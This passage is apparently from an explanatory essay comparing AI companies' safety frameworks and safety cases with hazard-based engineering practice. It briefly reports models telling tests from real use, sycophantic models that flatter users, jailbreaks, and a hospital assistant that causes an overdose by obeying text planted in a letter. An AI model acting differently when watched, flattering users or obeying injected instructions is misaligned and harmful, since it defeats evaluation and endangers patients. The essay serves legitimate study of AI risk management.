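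Bengio and colleagues consider the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that AI companies use, but are cautious about their effectiveness. Unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk. Few outsiders have assessed whether companies comply, and there are no standard external audits. Companies also have an uneven record of keeping earlier voluntary commitments.

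Safeguards are improving, but attackers still succeed relatively often. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which weakens any safety case that assumes models behave the same way in both. They published the assessment in February 2026, before OpenAI introduced its new reviews and before the AI Office could enforce the European rules. Their concern about numerical limits still matters for the method Clymer and colleagues propose, because a developer must set a limit before it can show that expected harm is below it.

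### Should developers start from capabilities or hazards?

Safety engineers have a more basic objection. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the engineering that supports it. A safety engineer starts by describing the system and its surroundings, then lists the hazards. The AI safety cases the paper reviews instead focus on dangerous capabilities and argue, shortly before release, that the model is safe to deploy.

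Starting from capabilities can leave out ordinary harms. An earlier paper by Clymer and others defined a catastrophe as billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes hazardous only when the damage reaches that level. A model that flatters its users, for example, might reinforce their biases or harm them psychologically without causing a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues similarly find that the frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and on intimate images made without consent. The biased answers in Khlaaf's example would be easy to miss for the same reason.

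Feakins and colleagues also think the argument comes too late. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and crash-free tests are only part of the evidence. For an AI model, they would start with the training data, which can include information relevant to weapons. Developers can't remove all of it from such large datasets, so they train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further protections, and record who accepted the remaining risk. This resembles the IET's preference for eliminating a risk before controlling it. If a red team then jailbroke the model, developers would ask why it had the information at all, as well as how to improve the filter.

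Developers have good reason to start with capabilities, which they can test before they know who will use a model or for what. A full list of hazards, by contrast, would have to cover every possible product. Developers also don't need to analyse how somebody might misuse an ability the model lacks. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI calls safety cases an aspirational "north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

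Feakins and colleagues accept some of this. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for general-purpose models, and they think the lack of industry standards makes it much harder to set safety requirements. They also see similarities between the two fields. The capability levels in AI frameworks resemble the safety integrity levels that engineers use for safeguards, and the system cards that developers publish with new models serve some of the same purposes as a hazard log.

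The disagreement is also smaller in practice than it sounds. The York researchers' own example of a safety case covers two "hazardous events", and one of them is the capability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In STPA's terms, the hazard would instead be the model actually giving such help to somebody who wants to use it. The 2025 example by Clymer and colleagues is closer to a hazard analysis than the work Feakins and colleagues mainly criticise, because it specifies the attacker, the route to harm and the amount of harm. OpenAI has also partly answered the complaint about timing. It now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

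The safety engineers' criticism is strongest for harms that require no unusual capability. The hospital's assistant can cause an overdose because it obeys text in a letter, and even a fairly weak model can do that. A capability threshold for weapons or cyber attacks would never identify this hazard. A developer could instead list hazards for a few common uses, such as medical drafting, and use capability tests to decide which scenarios to exercise first. Scenarios that the current model can't carry out would stay on the list to be tested again on the next model.
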